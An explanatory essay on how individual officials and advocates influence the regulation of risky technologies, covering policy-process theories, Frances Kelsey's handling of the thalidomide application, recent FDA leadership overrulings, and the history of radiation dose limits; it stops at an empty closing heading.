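# How individual officials and advocates shape the regulation of high-stakes technologies

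## What it means for one person to shape regulation

Governments regulate medicines, nuclear reactors, genetically engineered organisms and, more recently, artificial intelligence because a mistake with any of them can injure people who never agreed to the risk. Regulation here means the statutes that legislatures pass, the rules that agencies write under those statutes, and officials' decisions about particular products and facilities. Many people produce it, usually over years, but popular accounts of a rule's origin tend to focus on one person, such as a drug reviewer who refused a licence or a senator who reintroduced the same bill session after session.

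Those accounts may be right, but they are hard to check because the same outcome often has several explanations, any of which might be enough. The law may have required any official in that post to do what the celebrated one did. A technology that campaigners opposed may already have been losing money. Legislators who had ignored a campaigner for a decade may have changed their minds because of an accident that would have persuaded them without the campaigner.

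Scholars and laypeople also differ in how readily they explain politics through individuals. In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, the political scientist Fred Greenstein (1967) wrote that people outside social science would find it trite to claim that individuals matter in politics. He added that undergraduates explain events through the psychology of politicians until their teachers train them to think in impersonal categories. Most political scientists of his day avoided the subject. Greenstein's two tests for individual influence appear at the end of this section.

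### The stages of a rule

A safety rule typically moves through five stages: agenda, statute, rulemaking, licensing and enforcement. Individual influence depends on who applies the law at each stage and how much discretion it leaves them.

The process starts when people in government come to see something as a problem that calls for action. Few procedures govern this step. A committee chair can call hearings on reactor safety or on farm subsidies, and a minister can read a memo or leave it unread. Outsiders compete for the attention of these few people, but attention alone doesn't change the law. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a guide for policymakers from the think tank Brookings, treats adoption, the formal choice among competing ideas, as a separate phase.

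A bill's sponsor chooses its wording, a committee chair can often keep it from a vote, and a president or governor may veto it. The wording largely determines how much discretion the officials who carry out the law will have. A law that sets a numerical limit and a date leaves the agency little to add, while one that requires a product to be "safe" leaves officials to work out what safe means. Legislators also set the default rule, which determines what happens if the regulator does nothing. If applications take effect automatically after, say, ninety days, an official with doubts must act before the deadline. If nobody may proceed without a licence, the same official can stop a project by not signing.

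Rulemaking turns the statute into requirements that an engineer or a laboratory could follow. A US federal agency usually publishes a proposal, takes written public comments, and issues a final rule with its reasons. People harmed by the rule can then challenge it in court. The staff who write the first draft have considerable quiet influence, since most of the later argument is about their text. But the agency's head or commissioners decide what to issue, and judges may send the rule back.

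Licensing applies the rules to one drug or one plant. A single civil servant's influence can be most visible here, because one reviewer may be the one who judges whether the data are sufficient and can ask for more. Some proceedings also admit intervenors, who are outside parties with rights such as questioning witnesses. A private citizen can use those rights to challenge an agency's own experts.

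Inspections and penalties come next. Inspectors cannot visit everything, so they and their superiors choose where to look and which violations to forgive. These choices can weaken a strict rule in practice without any change to its text.

Officials can personally influence regulation when they have discretion. An official who has none will do what any other official would do. A law that gives her a great deal of discretion allows her to be either stricter or more lenient than her colleagues.

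### Kingdon's streams and windows

The best-known account of the early stages is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied the US federal government. According to Mucciaroni's *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Kingdon based it on panel interviews with more than 240 participants, mainly in health and transport policy. Kingdon rejected the textbook sequence in which politicians identify a problem, civil servants develop the options and the politicians pick the best one. He took his alternative from the 1972 "garbage can" model of decision-making in universities and similar organisations, in which problems, solutions and people looking for something to decide pile up together in no particular order.

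Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, lay out the resulting scheme. Three processes, which Kingdon called streams, run more or less independently of each other:

- **Problems.** Policymakers could attend to a very long list of problems and attend seriously to a few. Attention does not track any objective measure of importance. A disaster can attract it suddenly, but even a major event may not hold it unless it confirms a worry that people already had.
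- **Proposals.** Researchers, congressional staff, budget analysts and interest groups circulate ideas, test them on each other over lunch and revise them. Kingdon called the process "softening". The ideas that survive are technically feasible and tolerably cheap, fit the values of the specialists, and stand some chance with the public and elected politicians. This usually takes years, and people devise some of these solutions for quite different problems.
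- **Politics.** The people in power need a motive and an opportunity to act. A swing in the national mood may supply them, or pressure from parties and interest groups. Often nothing short of a change of government, or of the balance in Congress, will do.

Occasionally Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics line up, and a stalled proposal can pass. This opportunity is called a policy window. Attention soon moves on, and most windows close before anyone uses them. A serious proposal takes years to prepare and a window may last only months, so someone must have the proposal ready beforehand. That is the job of the policy entrepreneur, a person inside or outside government who invests time, reputation or money to get a particular policy adopted. In Kingdon's account, policy entrepreneurs have a solution ready, wait for a suitable problem to arise, and then persuade those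 in power that the solution addresses it.

In this account, the individual's part is real but limited. An entrepreneur seldom causes the disaster or wins the election that opens the window, but may do a lot to decide which proposal is adopted. Cairney and Zahariadis list luck alongside knowledge, power and tenacity among the things an entrepreneur needs. They also note that policymakers may give a problem sustained attention only once they know that a solution exists, so years of preparatory work can help put the problem on the agenda. For a historian, a draft that predates an accident is therefore better evidence of an entrepreneur's influence than a speech that follows it.

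Kingdon's framework suits the United States and the European Union, where power lies in many places, but seems to fit Britain less well, because one party can dominate Parliament and so control much of the process. It also has a reputation for being applied loosely. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, count more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book. But of 3,459 articles that cited the framework between 2014 and 2022, only 334 met their test for applying it, which was an explicit statement in the abstract. They quote an earlier review's complaint that researchers share Kingdon's vocabulary but not his definitions. Once a law has passed, anyone can say that a window must have been open, and this explains nothing unless the researcher has some independent sign of the window, such as an election, a disaster or a court deadline. The term "entrepreneur"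 is also used loosely. Pozen (2008) collected norm entrepreneurs, moral entrepreneurs, polarization entrepreneurs and "ethnification entrepreneurs" from American academic writing, and judged that the rhetoric had never been "so trendy or so plastic".

### Who pays, who benefits and who organises

Kingdon's scheme does not explain why some proposals meet so much more resistance than others. An older line of work does, and it is pessimistic about safety regulation. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups whose members each have a small stake will rarely organise, because every member can leave the effort to the rest. A handful of companies with a lot to lose do not have this problem. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (Melnick, 1998) summarises what Marver Bernstein, writing ten years before Olson, thought this meant for regulators. In his account, legislators create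 an agency during a brief period of public anger, and the public then loses interest. Left alone with the firms it oversees, the agency comes to value good relations with them, grows passive and eventually serves their interests, an outcome known as regulatory capture.

If Olson and Bernstein were simply right, costly protections for the general public would be rare and short-lived. The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that they were. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* recounts that in the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test such theories, especially capture theory. The resulting book, published in 1980, covered nine agencies. Wilson sorted policies by whether the costs and the benefits each fall on a few people or are spread over many. He meant the costs and benefits of a *change* in policy, as *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson,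 1980) notes, so the same agency can face different politics from one proposal to the next. The examples in the table come from a Stanford teaching sheet, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| | Benefits fall on a few | Benefits spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs spread widely** | Client politics (rivers and harbours projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

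Much safety regulation is what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. Everyone who takes medicine gains a little from stricter testing, while a few manufacturers pay for it and know exactly how much. Unlike the manufacturers, the beneficiaries are not organised, and some could not be. Cameron's textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the example of future victims of gun violence, who do not yet know who they are. Such a policy therefore passes only if somebody acts on the beneficiaries' behalf and makes politicians afraid of displeasing them.

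Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, is the standard example, and Melnick uses the political scientist Douglas Arnold's explanation of his influence. Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against the consumer, rather than organising consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. Newspapers and broadcasters spread the labels, challengers used them at elections, and voters who had paid no attention began to take notice. After Nader had shown several times that he could do this, the threat of a label was enough to influence legislators. Environmental groups copied the method with the "Dirty Dozen", a list of the legislators with the worst records.

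Some of the reformers of the 1960s and 1970s had read the capture theorists and drafted their statutes accordingly, with strict deadlines, court review and citizen suits, which let private people sue to enforce the law. Melnick's evidence indicates that these precautions largely worked. The US Environmental Protection Agency stayed at odds with the industries it regulated, and its rules grew stricter over time. He concludes that Olson's and Bernstein's accounts were "seriously incomplete" rather than wrong. He attributes the result to political conditions as well as to the reformers' skill. Congress had handed power to its subcommittees, judges had become more assertive, different parties held the White House and Congress, and journalists had turned adversarial after Vietnam and Watergate. These conditions made it easier for an advocate to rouse the public. Nader's success therefore has an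 institutional explanation as well as a personal one, and the two are hard to separate.

Two cautions apply to Wilson's table. First, Cameron does not use it in its original form, because lobbyists and legislators fight over who will bear the costs, and the final bill reflects who won. He instead sorts proposals by whether supporters and opponents are effectively organised. Second, concentrated interests can be on both sides. In 1977 American environmentalists allied with eastern producers of dirty coal to win a requirement for scrubbers, devices that clean power-station smoke. The economist Bruce Yandle called such partnerships "Baptists and bootleggers", since both groups gain when the law closes bars on Sundays. When a story credits a lone advocate with beating an industry, it is therefore worth checking whether part of that industry stood to profit. Melnick insists, however, that a firm's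 gain from a rule does not prove that the firm brought it about, and he regards the bootleggers as usually the junior partners.

### What policy entrepreneurs do

Kingdon and Wilson both allow for an energetic individual but say rather little about what that individual does. *Policy entrepreneurship and policy change* (Mintrom and Norman, 2009) identifies four elements of policy entrepreneurs' work: reading the setting, defining the problem, building teams and leading by example.

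Reading the setting, or "social acuity", means learning how influential people already think about an issue and what would persuade them. *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (Mintrom, 2019) gives Barack Obama's health insurance law as an example: several presidents had wanted to widen coverage, and Obama worked out how to keep groups with different interests together long enough to sign a bill.

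How people define a problem tends to determine which remedies look sensible. Over five decades, people have described tobacco as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a harmful product that adults may freely choose, and as an epidemic. Only the last description makes it a natural subject for public health officials.

Teams matter because no one person has all the necessary skills. In Minnesota, the campaign for school choice brought together outsiders, who had the ideas and grass-roots connections, and experienced legislators, who knew parliamentary procedure in detail. Advocates can also lead by example when decision-makers are cautious. Luetjens explains in *A primer on policy entrepreneurs* that showing a proposal working somewhere lowers both the real and the perceived risk of adopting it.

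Mintrom's account is useful as a description of the work but explains success less well, because so many of its illustrations are people who won. He draws on Kennedy for ambition, Gandhi for sociability and Martin Luther King for tenacity. Plenty of tenacious people have failed, and without them in the sample nobody can tell whether tenacity made the difference. The quantitative literature has the same selection bias. Mintrom also emphasizes teams and writes that no individual could do the work alone, so anyone who credits a change to one member of a team should explain why they chose that member. Asking the people involved may not settle the question, because Luetjens found that those whom researchers had identified as policy entrepreneurs would never use the term for themselves and thought they were just doing their jobs.

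### Greenstein's two tests

Whether a person mattered depends on what would have happened otherwise. Greenstein split this into two questions: whether the outcome would have been the same without the act (*action dispensability*), and whether another person in the same position would have acted the same way (*actor dispensability*).

In an invented case, a dam inspector named Hale refuses to sign the permit for filling a new reservoir because the builder has not supplied measurements of cracks in the concrete. The law forbids filling the reservoir without a signed permit, so it stays empty, and two years later the builder abandons the project.

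How much Hale's refusal mattered depends on what would have happened if Hale had signed. If the builder had money and crews ready, the reservoir would have started filling within weeks, so the refusal was necessary to keep it empty. If the bank had already withdrawn its loan, the reservoir would have stayed empty whatever Hale did. In an intermediate case, a court might have halted the filling a month later, so the refusal would have prevented only a month of filling, though a cracked dam could fail in that time.

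Whether Hale was replaceable depends on what a colleague would have done with the same file. If the inspectorate's manual tells staff to refuse any application without crack measurements, and Hale's colleagues follow the manual, then Hale was replaceable, however much the refusal mattered. The credit belongs to whoever wrote the manual and to the legislators who required a signature. If colleagues had signed three similar files that year, the explanation has to include something about Hale in particular. Greenstein says in a footnote that, strictly, the actor's personal characteristics are what is dispensable or not, and that aήandy way to reason about them is to imagine how the other available people would have performed. Sportswriters do the same when they rate a player by wins above replacement. Political Violence at a Glance, a blog on political conflict, applies the measure to politicians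 by analogy with basketball, where swapping one journeyman for another changes little but replacing LeBron James would change a lot.

The tests require different evidence. Testing the action requires evidence about the circumstances, such as the builder's finances, the other officials who could have said no, and the pending lawsuits. Testing the actor requires evidence about peers, and the best evidence is how colleagues, predecessors and successors handled comparable files. An advocate who holds no office is harder to test because there is no post that a substitute could have filled. The nearest equivalent is to ask whether another campaigner was ready to make the same demand.

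Greenstein argues that individuals have more effect where circumstances are open to change, but warns that it is circular to infer that circumstances were open from the fact that somebody changed them. He also warns that a snapshot of the constraints at the moment of decision will understate the effect of a skilled actor, who alters the surroundings over time. He expects personal differences to matter more where an issue is vague or remote and the consequences of acting are hard to assess, conditions that fit a new technology whose hazards nobody has yet measured.

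Neither test covers duration, so a third question is whether the change outlasted the person. If Hale retires and the next inspector signs the next permit without crack measurements, Hale's refusal stopped one reservoir but did not change regulation. If the legislature has by then written the measurements into the statute, every later inspector must ask for them, including those who would never have thought to do so. Bernstein's account of how agencies age is a reason to ask this question in every case, since he holds that regulators give up their gains in the years after a victory, when the public has stopped watching.

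## Frances Kelsey and the refusal to license thalidomide

Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is probably the best-known official to have kept a dangerous product off the market. The product was thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and became popular there as a sleeping pill and a remedy for nausea in pregnancy. On 12 September 1960 its American distributor, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to sell it in the United States. According to the historian Cheryl Warsh (2018), the application looked routine because it came with glowing reports from Europe, and the FDA gave it to Kelsey, its newest medical officer.

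Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, had started work on 1 August. In *Autobiographical Reflections*, a memoir published by the FDA, she recalls that thalidomide was the second application she received and that her supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill.

Kelsey worked under a law passed in 1938. The year before, a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent had killed 107 people, and Congress responded by requiring manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company didn't need a signed licence and could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within sixty days, even if the reviewer had forgotten the deadline, which Kelsey understood had happened once. A reviewer with doubts could declare the application incomplete, but had to list the deficiencies, and colleagues thought it unfair to hold one back for the next round. According to Scientific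 American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Kelsey sent a letter on 10 November, the fifty-ninth day, declaring the thalidomide application incomplete. A new sixty-day period then began.

This default rule was the reverse of the one in the invented dam case, where the reservoir stayed empty until an inspector signed. Kelsey had to object, with reasons, every time Merrell came back. (Anyone drafting a review of AI models before release faces the same choice of default.)

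### A file that stayed incomplete

Three people reviewed the application, and all three found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had trained in Germany and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of the German studies. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, asked how well the body absorbed the drug, since animals might have tolerated large doses only because they absorbed so little. Kelsey, who reviewed the human studies, later recalled about thirty doctors' reports, many of them closer to testimonials than to scientific work. She asked Merrell for better trials and evidence to support its claims.

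Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for some time. She thought this a strange side effect for a simple sleeping pill. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, travelled to Europe and came back suggesting that poor diet might be to blame. Kelsey wanted documentation and had the company ask its American investigators whether they had seen similar cases, and several had. On 25 May she wrote to Murray that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not forthrightly disclosed it, an accusation Murray thought slightly libellous.

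The neuritis led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy, because a drug that could injure an adult's nerves after three or four months might also harm a fetus exposed to it for up to nine. She had studied the antimalarial quinine in rabbits during the Second World War, and Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* recounts that she found the embryos could not break it down at all. Merrell had one study of thalidomide in pregnancy, covering only the last weeks. The company declined to run another but offered to put a warning on the label. Nobody at the FDA foresaw missing limbs, and Kelsey later described her objections as largely theoretical.

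Merrell wanted the drug in pharmacies by Christmas 1960, apparently the best season for sedative sales, and by late 1961 it was about to miss a second Christmas. Company staff wrote and telephoned "as often as three times a week", Kelsey told *Life* magazine, as quoted in University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*. They also complained to her superiors, who backed her judgement, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. In September 1961 Merrell brought its own investigators to a meeting with the FDA to argue for the drug. The criticism of the agency stopped when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because there were no data on the question.

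Kelsey later wrote an internal memo asking the FDA to pay attention to this kind of pressure, because a reviewer might give in to it rather than resign. "An experienced bureaucrat would not write that kind of memo," she says in the memoir.

On 30 November 1961 Murray telephoned to say that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link with birth defects. Merrell formally withdrew its application on 8 March 1962. The application was still under review when the harm came to light, although popular accounts usually say that Kelsey rejected the drug.

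### The damage abroad and in the United States

Smithsonian magazine reports 10,000 affected infants worldwide, not counting those who died in the womb. WETA reports more than 2,500 in West Germany. The usual American figure is 17. Kelsey's memoir breaks it down into ten cases that the FDA linked to tablets handed out for clinical trials in the United States, and seven or more in which the mother had obtained the drug overseas. She did not claim the count was complete. Doctors had handed out the tablets casually, and nobody knew how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug had caused.

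The ten trial cases show how little control the FDA had over a drug before approval. The 1938 law let companies distribute unapproved drugs for testing and set almost no rules for supervising the tests. Merrell had given the FDA the names of thirty or forty investigators. When the agency asked for a full list after the withdrawal, it received more than a thousand names. FDA historian John Swann, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, puts the final totals at more than 1,200 physicians and 15,000 to 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. The company had distributed about 2.5 million tablets. Its salesmen told doctors that approval was close, and some doctors were told they need not bother much with records. Kelsey could withhold the licence, but she had no say over this distribution and did not know how large it was.

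### How Kefauver's bill passed

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had been trying for years to strengthen the 1938 law. His antitrust subcommittee had held hearings on the drug industry, and his bill would have made manufacturers prove with well-controlled trials that a drug worked, in addition to proving that it was safe. It also included measures against high prices. In the early summer of 1962, his opponents in the Senate gutted the bill at a meeting he knew nothing about.

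An aide to Kefauver then tipped off the *Washington Post* about Kelsey. Morton Mintz, a reporter who had never written about medicines, recalled in Nieman Reports that he got the assignment because his editor wanted someone with a capacity for outrage. His article, published on 15 July 1962, credited Kelsey's "skepticism and stubbornness" with preventing "an appalling American tragedy". Seventeen days later, a Senate hearing revealed how widely Merrell had distributed thalidomide. Kelsey remembered that Congress then passed the amendments almost at once, and unanimously. President Kennedy signed them on 10 October.

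The Kefauver-Harris Amendments dropped the proposed price controls but required substantial evidence that a drug was effective for its intended use. They also required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold, so a drug could no longer reach the market because an official had missed a deadline. Senator Jacob Javits of New York added a late provision on consent after the FDA visited Merrell's doctors and found that many patients had not known they were taking an experimental drug. Under the new law and the regulations of 1963, companies had to send the FDA their safety data and trial plans before giving a drug to people.

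The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had held power over drug safety since 1938, and that the main changes of 1962 concerned efficacy, which had not been the problem with thalidomide. This fits Kingdon's account of proposals that are ready before a suitable problem appears. Kefauver had drafted the efficacy requirement for other reasons, and thalidomide created an opportunity to pass it. But the Cato Institute's point is only partly right, because the end of automatic approval and the controls on trials addressed weaknesses that the case had exposed.

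### How much depended on Kelsey

If Kelsey had sent no letter in November 1960, Merrell could have sold thalidomide for about a year before the news from Germany. Canada approved the drug, and children there were affected. Swann thinks the number of affected children in the United States "could have been thousands", which seems reasonable given the size of the market. By Greenstein's first test, Kelsey's letter mattered a great deal for that year.

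Kelsey's objections alone might not have kept thalidomide out for good. Merrell had agreed to put warnings about both neuritis and pregnancy on the label, and the FDA had accepted similar disclaimers for other drugs. If the German reports of birth defects had come a year or two later, the company might well have had its approval. Kelsey's letters delayed the drug until those reports settled whether it should be approved.

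It is harder to say whether another reviewer would have done the same. Geismar could have held up the application on chemistry alone, and the chemistry was still unsettled in January 1961. Several FDA doctors were already worried about drugs in pregnancy and infancy, and Kelsey writes that the question was "in the setting". She called the result a team effort and said she had accepted her presidential medal on behalf of many federal workers.

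An average colleague of Kelsey's could easily have approved thalidomide after one or two resubmissions. Many of the agency's dozen or so medical officers worked half-time, and some later went to work for drug companies. WETA cites historians who found that reviewers often approved applications based on careless tests. In 1960 the same bureau approved the first contraceptive pill, although only 132 women had taken it continuously for a year or more. Murray had also been on good terms with the staff before Kelsey arrived. Kelsey had no backlog and, by her own account, was naive about how the agency worked.

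Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, places less weight on the individual. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, he argues that its pharmacologists and medical reviewers had been raising their standards of evidence since the 1940s. The agency had sometimes weighed effectiveness before any statute required it, he argues, because it reasoned that a useless drug for a serious illness is not safe. Warsh draws on him to present Kelsey as one of a team that applied new professional standards. Carpenter also rejects the idea that catastrophe drives American drug policy. According to the magazine Asterisk, he calls Mintz's story a carefully timed leak, which suggests that the timing of the reform owed more to Kefauver than to luck.

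Carpenter's account explains well why Kelsey's superiors supported her and why a bill and draft rules were ready in 1962. It explains less well why the FDA did not approve this particular application, since the new standards were spreading unevenly and the agency had approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, the year the application arrived. He still considers her refusal important. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2010), he described it as the most vivid event in the making of the FDA's reputation, which is central to his explanation of the agency's power. Companies, doctors and members of Congress deferred to the FDA partly because they remembered thalidomide. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, praised the history but found it less useful for understanding why regulators act as they do.

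Kelsey therefore seems to have been much harder to replace as the reviewer of the thalidomide application than as a contributor to the 1962 law. Kefauver already had a bill, and the press would have reported on the German children harmed by the drug without her. But her story gave Congress an American heroine and a near miss at home when the bill was close to failing.

### What stricter review cost

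Sam Peltzman made the main economic criticism of the 1962 amendments in a 1973 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*. The number of new chemical compounds reaching the American market had fallen from roughly forty a year in the decade before the law to about sixteen a year in the rest of the 1960s. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed essentially the whole drop to them. He then weighed the value of the missing drugs against the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and estimated a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases. Around the same time, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many medicines reached American patients years later, a delay that became known as the "drug lag".

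Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962, after a peak at the end of the 1950s, so a forecast based on the boom years would overstate the loss. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, which had no such law, although the fall there was smaller. A simple count also gives a trivial variant the same weight as a major advance. When the FDA reviewed some 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged about a third of them ineffective, so at least some of the "lost" drugs would probably have been ineffective too.

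The British comparison suggests that the law did some harm, though probably less than Peltzman estimated. Part of the lag came from a shortage of reviewers, which was easier to fix. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and spend them on reviewers, and approvals sped up without any repeal of the efficacy requirement. Mintz blamed this arrangement for weakening oversight and noted that 13 dangerous drugs had left the market in the decade to 2002.

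A harder problem for the Kelsey story is that one of a reviewer's two possible mistakes is easier to see than the other. Newspapers can photograph the victims of a harmful approval, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it exists. Like the future victims of gun violence in Cameron's example, they cannot organise. Kelsey's fame can only have given reviewers more reason for caution. Doctors now prescribe thalidomide itself for complications of leprosy and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow.

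### When senior officials overrule reviewers

In Kelsey's time, the medical officer signed the letters to companies. By the time she recorded her memories, a division director signed them. Today the head of an FDA centre can overrule the whole review team, so a single person's influence may now be greatest two or three levels above Kelsey's old post.

Peter Marks, who for nine years directed the FDA centre responsible for vaccines and gene therapies, used this power to approve a treatment. In 2023 he overruled staff who opposed Elevidys, Sarepta Therapeutics' gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In 2024 he overruled them again and extended its use to patients who could no longer walk, although the main trial had missed its primary goal. Families had pressed hard for access, and patients had few alternatives. In 2025 two teenagers who could no longer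 walk died of liver failure after treatment, and that November the FDA removed such patients from the label. By Greenstein's tests, Marks's decisions mattered a lot because the official reviewers had reached the opposite conclusion, but the extension to patients who could no longer walk lasted less than two years.

Vinay Prasad, the second person to hold the job after him, mostly used the power to refuse. In February 2026 he personally signed a letter refusing to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. BioSpace's *FDA’s Circle of Trust Is Shrinking, Making Many Decisions Feel Like ‘Fiat’*, citing STAT News, reported that he had overruled David Kaslow, the head of the vaccines office, and other staff who thought the application was fit for review. Kaslow wrote a memo opposing the decision, according to BioSpace's *Makary, Prasad Under Fire as FDA Turmoil Reaches President Trump*. President Trump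 then complained to the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, about the agency's handling of vaccines, and within days the FDA accepted an amended application.

Prasad had an argument that Kelsey would have recognised. Kopp (2026), in *FDA's Straight Shooter*, defends the FDA's refusal by arguing that Moderna had compared its vaccine in people over 65 with one that federal advisers do not recommend for that age group, which could make the new product look better than it was. That is a reasonable objection to the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the FDA should refuse to examine the data at all, which was the subject of Kaslow's dissent. Kelsey's objections, by contrast, had the support of the chemist and the pharmacologist who worked on the thalidomide application with her.

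Prasad left at the end of April 2026. The New York Times' *Divisive FDA vaccine regulator resigns* reported that biotech leaders and investors had long lobbied the White House to remove him, while Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called his departure a loss to independent researchers. Makary left two weeks later. By then, at least ten people had held the top posts at the FDA's two main review centres since the start of 2025, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. In November the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner. On 1 December, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported another temporary appointment.

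This turnover offers a rough test of how much Prasad mattered, because his successors inherited some of the same applications. Moderna's vaccine won approval in August 2026. So did Tudriqev, Replimune's melanoma treatment, which the FDA had rejected twice under Prasad. But those rejections cannot be put down to Prasad alone, because BioSpace's *Replimune’s melanoma drug would have been rejected again* shows that the review team wanted to turn Tudriqev down a third time. A senior official at the centre overruled them, relying partly on a 10–3 vote of outside advisers. Results from the trial meant to confirm the benefit are not due until 2030.

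In July 2025, the FDA rejected Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne, with Prasad reportedly overriding two senior officials. The agency rejected it again after he left. Capricor's chief executive, Linda Marbán, believes the FDA has disliked the product since Prasad's time there. But the new leadership may have independently concluded that the evidence was weak.

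## Scientists and the limits on radiation exposure

Small doses of radiation are harder to regulate than thalidomide, whose harm was hard to miss once doctors looked for it. Any cancers the radiation causes look like other cancers and are too few to stand out, so officials have to rely on an assumption about the effects of doses too low to study. Some critics of the American limits blame that assumption on a few geneticists of the 1940s and 1950s. Another common account is that two scientists at a government-funded laboratory forced the limits down around 1970.

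### From a tolerance dose to a straight line

In 1934 two committees of radiation specialists, one American and one international, recommended a "tolerance dose", the first numerical limit on exposure. The name implied that the body could take a certain amount of radiation without harm. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that the committees worked from incomplete data and flawed research. After the Second World War the American committee halved the limit for workers and renamed it the "maximum permissible dose", acknowledging that lower doses might still harm some people. By about 1960 both committees assumed that no dose could be certified as safe.

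The usual form of that assumption is the linear no-threshold model (LNT), in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Specialists measure dose in rem, which accounts for how the biological effects of radiation vary by type. The average American receives about 620 millirem (thousandths of a rem) a year, roughly half from natural sources and half from medical imaging, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025).

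A 2006 review by the US National Academies, known as BEIR VII, estimated that a dose of 10 rem would cause cancer in about one person in a hundred. On the linear model, 1 rem would then cause cancer in one person in a thousand, and 0.1 rem, the present annual limit for the public, in one in ten thousand. If a million people each received 0.1 rem, the linear model would predict 100 extra cancers, while a model with a threshold at, say, 5 rem would predict none.

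Counting cases could not show which prediction was right. About 40 percent of Americans develop cancer at some point, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), so the 100 cases would be impossible to distinguish from some 400,000 others. Among survivors of the atomic bombings, risk is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

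If every dose carries some risk, exposure below the limit is still risky. Regulators therefore added a requirement to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Suppose a repair would expose a worker to 2 rem, well under the annual limit of 5, and a cheap lead screen would halve the dose. ALARA requires the plant to use the screen, but not to spend a million dollars removing the last hundredth of a rem. Between those extremes, the operator and the inspector have a good deal of discretion over what counts as reasonable.

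### Muller, fallout and the charge of suppression

Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, showed in the 1920s that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. According to Walker, this work persuaded other scientists that radiation had no safe threshold, at least for inherited damage. Muller won the Nobel Prize for it in 1946, and in Stockholm that December he said the evidence ruled out a threshold dose.

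The question became a public issue in the mid-1950s, when American, Soviet and British hydrogen bomb tests scattered fallout over populated areas far from the test sites. Scientists disagreed sharply about the danger. In 1956 a genetics panel of the National Academy of Sciences, which included Muller, treated genetic harm as proportional to dose and called for a cap on the population's average exposure. The two standards committees lowered their limits for workers again and recommended limits for the public for the first time. To protect future generations, they proposed that large populations receive on average no more than 5 rem over thirty years, or 0.17 rem a year. The dispute faded after a 1963 treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries, though scientists never fully settled it.

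Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has argued in many articles that this history is a scandal. He says that shortly before the Nobel lecture, Muller received results from Ernst Caspari and Curt Stern at the University of Rochester, who had irradiated fruit flies at a low dose rate and found no clear increase in mutations. Muller recognised that the finding mattered and wanted someone to repeat the experiment, but he still told the Stockholm audience that no threshold existed. Calabrese also accuses the 1956 panel of hiding how widely its members' estimates of genetic damage differed. If he is right, a few people with a shared conviction misled everyone who later relied on them.

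One weakness in the charge of suppression is that Caspari and Stern published their experiment in the journal *Genetics* in 1948. Asking for a repeat was also a normal response to a result that contradicted earlier ones. Jan Beyea, a physicist who has written one of the longer rebuttals, argues that Calabrese misreads the historical record. Muller probably spoke with more certainty in Stockholm than the evidence allowed, but overconfidence is much less serious than what Calabrese alleges.

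The standard also probably did not depend on the lecture. Muller's fly experiments had been public for almost twenty years, and the committees had other reasons to tighten their limits after the war, since nuclear fission had created many unfamiliar radioactive substances and far more people were going to encounter them. Muller's experiments also provided evidence about inherited mutations, whereas today's argument is mostly about cancer. For cancer, the committees adopted the no-threshold assumption as a precaution while admitting they did not know whether it was true. By Greenstein's first test, Muller's research mattered a great deal to how scientists thought about heredity in the 1940s, but someone who rejected all of it would still have to account for the cancer data from Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

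### Gofman and Tamplin's 17,000 cancers

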